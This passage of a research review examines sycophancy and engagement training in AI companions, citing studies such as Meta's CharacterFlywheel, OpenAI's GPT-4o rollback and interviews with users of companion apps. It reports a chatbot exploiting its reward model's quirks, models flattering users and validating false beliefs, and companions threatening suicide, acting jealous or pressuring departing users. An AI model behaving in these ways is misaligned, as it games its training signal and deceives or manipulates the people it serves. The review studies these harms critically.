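The most detailed public account of training for a companion-like product also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more and wanted the characters to follow their instructions.

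Each version began with Meta's Llama 3.1. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked possible replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on these rankings and used it to train the chatbot. They then released the new version, collected fresh conversations and repeated the process. Models that predicted whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up played a smaller part by helping to select training examples.

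After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with the current one in seven-day trials on randomly chosen users. It measured breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, meaning how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of eight versions improved on their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which had no real change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. The reward model trained on user conversations had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. The chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's quirks. The team has since treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

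The model also followed instructions more closely. Its score on a general instruction-following test rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, still below the 87.5% scored by the Llama model it came from. More relevant here, its characters broke their instructions less often. When testers mildly provoked each character to see whether it would stay in role, the share of replies that broke its instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell from about 27% to 16% over all fifteen versions.

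Training a companion to follow instructions can make it more or less agreeable, depending on the persona. If Dana has written the devoted Tom, this training makes him less likely to defend Kate, because doing so breaks his instructions. If she has written the frank Tom, empty praise breaks his instructions and becomes rarer. Better instruction-following therefore helps users who ask for pushback and then complain that the model won't give it, but it doesn't help someone who has asked for devotion and would be better off with a second opinion.

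Other changes look more like the pleaser problem. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users presumably welcomed both changes, and less preaching isn't bad in itself. But a character can flatter users or disagree with them whether it is cheerful or gloomy.

Nie and colleagues came closest to addressing agreement when they explained why they did not train directly on thumbs-up. Users tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and the team found that a model of this signal reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. Version 12's failure made them more cautious.

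### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

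According to OpenAI, the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

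The formula shows how a new signal can shift training from favouring honesty to favouring agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal favours honest replies by 0.3 and the thumbs-up signal favours agreeing ones by 0.41. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined score favours honesty by about 0.16, and a tilt strength of 10 reduces agreement from 50% to 17%. With equal weights, the combined score favours agreement by about 0.05, and the same tilt strength raises agreement from 50% to 63%. The change in weights is enough to cause this difference, without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

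OpenAI's checks before release had not caught the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It chose to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. This kind of trial cannot reveal a fault that users enjoy, because their enjoyment is counted as success.

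This is the clearest public case of approval training contributing to sycophancy, and the account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in explaining the episode well. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the change that signal caused. The April update also can't explain why Ayrin's Leo had already begun to say yes to everything around January.

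### What the business model rewards

A company could avoid training on any of these signals, but it still has to earn money. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in companion apps. People come because they are lonely, and the company gains from keeping them attached, whether or not they become less lonely. Many apps are free at first and charge for romantic content or richer personalities, so deeper attachment can lead directly to a sale.

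How strongly this favours long conversations depends on how the company makes money. A subscriber pays the same for ten hours of use as for a hundred, but ten hours cost the company less to provide. The company mainly needs her to renew, and she may renew because she trusts a companion that is sometimes blunt. Advertising rewards time spent more directly. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. They note that advertising is not yet a main source of income for these apps.

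They leave general chatbots out of their argument because their makers have different incentives. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT as a tool for work, where a wrong answer can cost a customer money. It withdrew the April update even though users in its trial had liked it, which suggests that reputation can outweigh a good short-term result. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests, however, that sycophancy may last in companions because designers want engagement and algorithms are optimized for it, so changing the training would not remove the motive.

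Commercial pressure does not always make a companion pleasing, though. Muldoon and Parke describe a study of Replika reviews on Google's app store that found about 800 reports of companions introducing sexual content uninvited and ignoring requests to stop. They suggest that this behavior came from the company's wish to sell romantic subscriptions.

### What deployed chatbots do when users are vulnerable

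Outsiders seldom see what a company rewards, but they can study how its chatbot behaves. Chu, Wu and colleagues did this in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (June 2026), using about 47,000 turns of conversation. They kept 98 transcripts donated by Character.AI users and 47 donated by Replika users. The other 386 transcripts came from a study in which 110 people talked every week for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had a memory that lasted between sessions.

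A language model sorted each user message into one of five types: distress about events, inner distress, a request for help, a significant belief, or nothing vulnerable. It sorted the chatbot's replies into seven types, including practical advice, follow-up questions, validation, agreement with a belief, and a category for pushback, limits and referrals. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that would best explain it. From this they calculated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

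None of the three systems mainly agreed with people in distress. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. When users expressed inner distress, it was 25 percentage points more likely to do so than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of reply. When users stated a significant belief, GPT-4.1 agreed several times as often as in other situations, but even then it was more likely to ask a question than to agree.

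Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to ask follow-up questions. The probability fell by about 8 points a week when users expressed inner distress, and by 6.5 points a week when they were upset about events. Replies that pushed back, set limits or referred the user elsewhere became more common in response to inner distress. But across all GPT-4.1 conversations, only 8% of these replies challenged what the user had said. The rest set limits or referred the user elsewhere for help.

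This looks like a loss of friction, but further training is unlikely to be the cause if the same model served all four weeks. Growing memory or a change in what people disclosed could explain it. The researchers found no significant change in the mix of user message types, but what people said within each type may still have changed.

Only some of the comparisons between users fit the pleaser problem. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness when they were upset about events. Replika asked similar users more questions about inner distress and agreed less with their beliefs. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because some of the groups were small.

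The audit has several other weaknesses:

- The users and settings differed as well as the chatbots. People had chosen which Replika and Character.AI conversations to donate, whereas the GPT-4.1 conversations came from an organised study.
- The Character.AI transcripts covered 112 characters, and the researchers could not see their configurations. A harsh persona and a devoted one may have averaged out.
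- The labelling model found only about a third of the pushback, limits and referrals that the human coders found, so these replies were more common than the figures suggest.
- The method considers only the latest user message. The chatbot's own previous reply helped to predict the next one, so the method leaves out something that matters.

A reward that explains a companion's behaviour is not necessarily the one the company used. A Replika may ask many questions because of its training, its system prompt or a safety filter, and Chu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish between these causes.

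### Whether engagement training produces agreement

There is fairly good evidence that training on approval signals, such as thumbs-up ratings, is linked to sycophancy. OpenAI and Meta both connected the two in their own systems. The evidence is much weaker for the argument that companies train companions for engagement, meaning longer or more frequent use, and that companions become agreeable because people enjoy agreement.

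The companies' papers did not measure agreement. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, regenerated replies and return visits. Han and colleagues measured hearts, helpfulness and safety, and checked the replies for tone. Nie and colleagues measured the widest range of things, from emojis to false refusals, but did not report how often characters endorsed a user's mistaken view. A direct test would have the same mistaken users talk to a model before and after engagement training, and count how often each version agreed with them.

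Longer use is a poor substitute for such a test because many things affect it. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. On Meta's platforms, letting characters create pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and this didn't require them to agree with users. Disagreement can also keep a conversation going. If Tom tells Dana that she is being unfair to Kate, she may argue with him for an hour, whereas "You're right, cut her off" gives her little reason to reply.

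Some users want resistance. Muldoon and Parke mention research on men who trained Replika to be an ideal girlfriend but still wanted limited spontaneity and sassiness. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants set up their own support chatbots, and several wanted the chatbots to express opinions and emotion. One wrote, "I just want to hear the truth", and another told a cyberpunk character to swear and vent along with them. Some found the replies "too neutral and calm". These people would presumably rate a companion higher if it talked back.

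Opinion about ChatGPT's sycophancy is also divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in 9.5% of users' discussions of it and positive feelings in 10%. Some users worried that constant validation could lead people to cut others off, while some valued it as a form of therapy.

Even when people differ in which replies they prefer, training one model for everyone can remove the replies a minority prefers. In the earlier example, two in five raters preferred the disagreeing reply, but strong training nearly eliminated it. Most real users may also prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one after trying all three. A reward model can preserve the minority's preference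 by taking the persona into account. Meta's reward model receives the character's instructions along with the conversation, so it can learn that people who talk to a blunt character want bluntness. But this helps only users who have asked for bluntness, because when the persona doesn't specify, the reward model has to rely on what most people liked.

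## Whether users' choices match what they value later

Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* chose a sycophantic chatbot, and they were also asked why. Five hundred American adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had a three-turn conversation with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o, but one affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then picked the chatbot they would most want to keep talking to.

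Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) preferred the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. This preference held regardless of the topic or which chatbot they had tried first. The other 227, nearly half, preferred one of the alternatives.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Some participants seem to have chosen a chatbot for company and others for a second opinion. The question may have favoured the chatbot that was better company, since someone can enjoy talking to one chatbot and still prefer another's advice about a divorce.

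Because ordinary models already lean towards sycophancy, the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. This made it less validating than ChatGPT normally is, so participants' choice between it and a strongly agreeable chatbot doesn't show that people want more agreement than they already get.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its 1,500 participants made economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, sometimes after discussing them with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These effects are tiny, and the last is only borderline significant, but all three favor the ordinary chatbot.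 The difference between models was larger, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation people like best. That level could be higher for a lover or a best friend than for an investment adviser.

### Accuracy and approval

People often say they want the truth from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), many people wanted AI to admit when it was uncertain. Some also wanted warmth, and one asked it to "be soft spoken" and to be understanding when they struggled to say what they needed. These wishes don't have to conflict, because a truthful reply can be soft-spoken.

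Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined what people approve of when they actually talk to a more truthful chatbot. They used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas. The objective persona put accuracy first and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, but was supposed to remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic persona looked for reasons the user might be right and raised concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic persona agreed even at the expense of accuracy. A fourth version had no persona instructions.

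The researchers first tested all four versions without human participants. The versions performed almost the same on general-knowledge questions, but they differed sharply on a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policies: stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one version and rated it for respect, satisfaction and trust on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective persona, after statistical adjustment.

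| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| No persona | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The persona that was most accurate under pressure was the least popular. People also trusted it about half a point less than the model without a persona. But the two sycophantic personas did no better than the model without a persona on any of the three ratings, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want extra flattery.

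The objective persona had no obvious benefits to offset its unpopularity. People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of policy discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% for the ordinary model, which is useful only if they had been too confident. Another 198 people wrote emails complaining about a wrong delivery and a noisy neighbour, then revised them using the chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the emails ended up about equally good. However, the emails were easy to write, and the policy questions had no agreed answers. Honest feedback might help more when someone is about to make a serious mistake.

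The participants never saw the accuracy tests, so these results don't mean that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Naveed and Fain's prompts changed both whether the objective persona disagreed and how it expressed disagreement, so the results also don't show which of the two people disliked. If the problem is tone, a developer can fix it with gentler wording. But the experiment with chatbots A, B and C suggests that tone is not the whole explanation, because those chatbots had the same instructions on tone and most people still chose agreement.

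### Five doses of warmth

All of these people were judging a chatbot they had just started using. Kirk and colleagues followed participants for four weeks and changed the model's warmth by modifying its internal computations rather than its prompts.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to them:

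> new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added. To find the vector, the researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one inviting a bond and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding ones more likely. They applied the vector to one of the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024.

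The researchers used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual. At 1, it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. A system prompt could have had a similar effect, but participants might have undone it by asking the model to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

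The vector also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, slightly beyond the range used with participants. The warmer companions in this experiment were therefore probably more agreeable too, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 completed at least one conversation. Each received one of the five doses at random and talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated British policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

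### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study motivation distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may keep going back to slot machines without enjoying them anymore.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the model was, on scales from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, people found relationship-seeking models (doses of 0.5 and 1) 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), but not more helpful. Appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, the warmest setting.

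The warm models also lost much of their advantage. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models had slowly fallen because people were tiring of their charm, while ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much because people were getting used to their reserve.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Those with warm models scored 6 points higher. Distress rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer models, even as people felt less connected to the model and less understood by it.

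The researchers also calculated each participant's trend in liking and in wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45% | 14% |
| **Liking fell** | 23% | 18% |

Kirk and colleagues worry about the 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less, which they see as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one would add one person to this group. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm model to political ones with a cold model, they estimated one additional person for every 11.

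"Dependence" is a strong word for this. The table uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness barely rose counts the same as someone who became desperate. Most of the rise in distress also came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may reflect sadness at a farewell rather than craving. The largest group enjoyed the model more as they became more attached to it, which also happens in a good friendship.

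Other measures partly supported the idea that wanting had grown. Participants with warm models scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. At the end, participants could spend a few extra minutes, unpaid, saying goodbye to their model. Among those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as in the group that had talked to it once. But participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones.

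A smaller study of general AI use found a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI higher after more than a year than they had at the start, while their stated motivation for using it fell. Their negative attitudes to AI weakened along with their positive ones, so they may have grown indifferent rather than disappointed.

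Kirk and colleagues found that warm models had no measurable benefit for mental health. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with cold models, warm models had no effect on emotional health and an effect of 0.04 standard deviations on social health, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

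After a month, people who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but replaced something better. The comparison with the one-session group was not randomised either. Nobody in this trial had chosen their companion's manner, and few were probably as lonely as many people who seek one out.

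### What a developer would learn from ratings

Companies usually train chatbots on ratings of single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. A developer who compared the warm and cold models after one conversation would overestimate the warm models' later lead almost threefold. The warm models were still ahead after twenty sessions, so early ratings correctly showed which models people would prefer later but exaggerated how strongly. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but people's preferences may well have settled before then.

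A developer guided by these ratings would choose a dose of about 0.5 rather than build the most devoted companion possible, because the highest dose put people off. Attachment and the intention to seek more AI companionship also peaked at about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already as warm as a dose of about 0.3. These are averages, though, and someone who has written "adores me" into a persona may like a much higher dose.

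Measuring use over weeks instead of collecting ratings would not solve the problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models a platform whose owners want to serve its users but can observe only how much they use it. In the model, when what users want in the moment differs from what they want on reflection, they can have long sessions that do them little good, and changes to the platform can steadily raise use until they suddenly quit. Ayrin's path from 56 hours in one week to hardly opening the app looks a little like this, though she had also found new friends. More use can also make people happier, depending on what causes it. Usage data may make a companion that keeps a user up past midnight look as successful as one that remembers her exam.

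*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. One example is a user who repeatedly asks what to text a partner and sends whatever Claude writes. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these effects got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

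Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings were above average when people had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and mostly still held them. Approval fell when people noticed a mistake, and many never did. This pattern partly reflects the method, because the researchers often identified cases of people acting against their values by the regret they expressed. Severe problems were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common one, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

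A company doesn't have to train its chatbot directly on users' approval. It can use a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models of this kind to choose among 32 candidate replies, the rate of sycophantic replies changed little. They conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to reduce sycophancy.

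### Users who want a companion to disagree

Sara Megan Kay began using Replika in 2021 and considers her companion, Jack, her husband. "He is generally agreeable in nature, but he isn't afraid to tell me no," she told Axios for *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. She said they talk through their differences and then make up their own minds. She rejects the idea that people like her don't understand what they are using. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said. Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, who says he has spoken with more than 10,000 of its users, called sycophancy the hardest problem to solve in companion AI.

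Kay's account is good evidence that a companion can be affectionate and still disagree with its user. But she enjoys these discussions, so a company could learn to provide them from her ratings alone. The harder case is disagreement that a user dislikes at the time but appreciates later.

Some people come to want disagreement only after flattery has misled them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analyses Reddit posts, including one from a user who believed a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. When the user realised the praise was flattery, they lost all motivation and gave up. About 8% of the discussions concerned instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. One person had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and correct errors gently, and reported that it now pushed back.

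Others want affirmation and have thought about why. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, were divided over how agreeable the chatbots were. One found them "too pro-me", and another complained that they never made people question their own behaviour. Participants who valued the agreeableness often lacked people who would support them that way. A man in another study, who used his companion to calm down between therapy sessions, had been frustrated by a therapist who kept offering advice. "I didn't want advice," he said. "I just wanted someone to listen and say, 'I get you.'" He may have thought about his preference for validation as carefully as Kay did about wanting argument.

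### Second thoughts

That man was one of sixteen young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), all of whom had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Most thought the relationship had been good for them overall. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five had gone back. One woman returned after only a few days because living without her companion felt "like taking drugs". It is hard to say whether leaving or returning better reflected what she wanted.

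Two of the others had ended their relationships and judged them very differently. A young man who had used his companion to relieve stress during exams said, "Part of me wishes that it had never happened at all." A young woman called hers "a trial run" that gave her the confidence to make friends when she started college. During the relationship, she had sometimes put her phone in a drawer so that she would study instead of texting, and she would have liked the company to help her limit her use. Putting the phone away is better evidence of her considered preference at the time than a thumbs-up would be, because she was acting against an impulse she expected to have.

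Users' regret can come from other people's disapproval rather than from the companion itself. One interviewee began to doubt herself after watching videos that mocked people who turn to AI for emotional support. Another said the worst part of the relationship was that he couldn't tell anyone. People who feel ashamed may call a helpful companion a mistake, while people who have defended one to sceptical friends may be slow to admit that it has stopped helping.

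Surveys taken beforehand have a different weakness, since hardly anyone asked in general terms says they want flattery, and people can sincerely value honesty without having imagined hearing it when they're upset. In an earlier part of the study with chatbots A, B and C, participants said they looked to people close to them more than to AI for understanding and validation. Yet most of those who later tried the three chatbots chose the one that gave them the most understanding and validation.

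Asking people afterwards isn't a neutral test either, because using a companion can change what they want. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, at least when they decided straight away. Kirk and colleagues' participants also came to see a warm model as more of a friend, by 14 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. A user who is content after a year may not be able to tell whether she has discovered something valuable or lowered her standards.

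A better test would let people configure a companion and use it for some months. Researchers would then show them where it had agreed with something false or unwise, let them try other settings, and ask which they wanted to keep. None of these studies did this. People's answers would still depend on which examples the researchers picked, and a company that used those answers to overrule someone's current choice would have to justify limiting that person's autonomy.

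## Companions without needs and companions that simulate them

A companion that disagrees with its user still differs from a human friend. Dana can write Tom to be frank and to object when she plans to cut off her sister. But he won't need a lift to the airport, turn down an invitation because he is tired, or stop seeing her if she keeps insulting him. A human friend has interests of her own, can refuse and can leave. Philosophers who doubt that people can be friends with machines have argued, for different reasons, that each of these differences matters.

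### Interests, refusal and exit

The philosopher Shannon Vallor told New Humanist (2024) that AI systems are "mathematical mirrors of our minds" rather than minds. The University of Helsinki's *Writing exercise about AI companionship* quotes passages from her book *The AI Mirror* that apply this image to romance chatbots. She writes that a human partner has needs to meet, time to fill and values to live by. She thinks the richest part of love is discovering that you are as committed to your partner's possibilities as to your own. On this view, a partner's needs are more than a burden, because without them care would have nothing to achieve.

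*AI & relationships*, a blog post about the book, describes a related idea that Vallor takes from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Another person is "always more than what my consciousness can mirror", and truly meeting her makes me feel responsible. Tom can surprise Dana because the model fills in whatever his persona leaves open, but she can delete any claim he has on her.

The ability to refuse matters because a yes means more from someone who could have said no. When a friend gives up her Saturday to help Dana move house, Dana learns how much the friend cares. Vallor points out that a chatbot keeps engaging however rude the user is, and that a user who enjoys a little coldness can set it to be distant. A chatbot that refuses because the user set it to do so is closer to obeying than refusing.

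The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that AI systems can't be good friends because they lack attitudes such as care and good intentions. It adds that if they acquired these attitudes, they would be slaves to humans, which would also rule out a good friendship. On this argument, giving a companion real interests without the power to refuse would create a new problem.

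In *Love and Robots*, a Rackham Graduate School profile, the philosopher Sven Nyholm describes three things that people look for in love: a good match, a partner who values them as individuals, and commitment. An engineer could program a robot to follow someone around, but commitment is a kind of choice, and people value it partly because the other person could leave. By this standard, the devoted Tom's "you'll always have me" has little value because he cannot leave.

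Nyholm's doubts are mainly about existing machines. According to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*, he thinks that people care about what others think, and that robots can't create this intimacy because they have no emotions. But he can imagine a robot that weighs its options by its own values, which would come close to choosing. *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, which he co-wrote, calls mutual love with advanced sex robots "not an altogether impossible proposition".

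### The case for friendship with machines

John Danaher, another philosopher, thinks critics of robot friendship ask too much. In a 2017 essay for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he starts from Aristotle's three kinds of friendship. People value some friends for their usefulness and others for the pleasure of their company. In the highest kind, friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say a robot can't meet these conditions because it has no inner life to share and only appears to care.

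Danaher replies that nobody can look into a human friend's mind either, so we judge whether friends care by how they act. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* quotes his view that "certain consistent performances" are enough in ordinary friendships. He argues that if a robot performed as well, it would be arbitrary to demand more, though in 2017 he thought that no robot did.

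He also argues that a friendship can fall short of the ideal and still be good, as when a tennis partner lies about his job but is still fun to play with. A robot might help human friendships, for example by assisting an elderly woman so that she depends less on her friends and can meet them as an equal. Danaher's later *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) defends the stronger claim that robots can plausibly be friends of the highest kind.

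The point about lesser friendships is hard to fault. Vera's companion Teddy can be good company whether or not he could leave her. The argument from performance is less convincing for companions that users configure, because it relies on behaviour being the only evidence. Dana has other evidence about Tom, because she can open his settings, delete the sentence that makes him adore her and see whether the adoration stops. Danaher could answer that a human friend's affection also has causes, such as upbringing, and that knowing them doesn't make it false. But nobody can change a friend's upbringing the way Dana can change Tom's settings.

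Outsiders can also check whether a companion is able to refuse requests or leave, which they can't do with feelings. Whether Tom can turn down a request or end the relationship depends on how his software works, regardless of whether the model feels anything.

### Companions that ask for care

If the trouble with a companion is that it needs nothing, a developer could make it act as though it had needs. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes what this can be like for users, drawing on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while others used general chatbots. Most also shared excerpts from their chats.

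A woman who used the app Maoxiang told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he repeatedly asked whether she meant it or was only there because he fulfilled some need of hers. "I kept swearing," she said, but he wouldn't believe her. A man whose partner ran on ChatGPT told her he was tired of studying and asked how she was. She replied that his tiredness made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her when his life got better. He asked what was worrying her, and the conversation turned from his exhaustion to her stated fear of losing him.

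Reassurance may eventually calm an insecure human partner but may not calm an insecure persona, because the description of its insecurity can stay in the model's context after the user's reassurances have dropped out. The companion could then keep asking for the same comfort for years. Chen and Hiniker did not examine the configurations, so this is only a possible explanation.

Users can feel obliged to respond even when they know they are talking to an AI. Feng and colleagues cite *Too human and not human enough* (2024), a study of emotional dependence on Replika by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, for its evidence that users felt obligations towards their companions. The Maoxiang user understood that the platform might be nudging her when her companion wrote first, but she still thought he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking.

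*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* analyses four traits, including high attachment anxiety. But simulated needs may do some good. Danaher suggests that treating robots as more than tools could train people's empathy. Looking after someone is also part of what many people want from a relationship. The Maoxiang user's difficulty was that her care never seemed to succeed.

### Possessive companions and difficult goodbyes

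Another woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had dated a Character.AI companion based on a character from a book. She hadn't read the book and didn't know that the character had a mental illness. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

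A second Character.AI user had a human boyfriend, and her companion acted jealous when she mentioned him. She started calling him her "boy best friend", which the companion responded to a little better. While she was visiting her boyfriend's city, she got phone notifications asking why she was with someone else and saying, "I could be better."

Neither companion had the pleaser problem. Both objected to what their users did and made many demands. When the Maoxiang companion's user asked him to stop turning every topic into sex, he refused and told her that sexuality was part of his nature. A companion that can refuse requests may therefore still ignore its user's limits.

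Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined manipulative replies to departing users in *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025), which, Chen and Hiniker report, documents companions that act disappointed when users leave. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's own study decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later to find material for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

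Vallor calls such statements lies because a chatbot does not experience time, so time cannot drag for it. The same Replika had given a more generous reply on another occasion, when its user said she would like to go out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her but added that "until then, you always have me".

Chen and Hiniker's interviews can't establish their conclusion that companies design companions to hold on to users. Lovers in novels beg and threaten, so a model that has learned from fiction may do the same when it plays a disturbed character, even if nobody designed it to retain users. In the suicide case, the persona came from a book, and the threat didn't save the relationship.

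The financial link is clearest in the account of a woman who used the app BIMOBIMO. When she argued with her companion, he angrily blocked her and she had to win him back. The quarrels quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. The company could profit from these arguments whether or not anyone had planned them.

The study had only 16 participants, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share.

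### Making room for a companion's wishes

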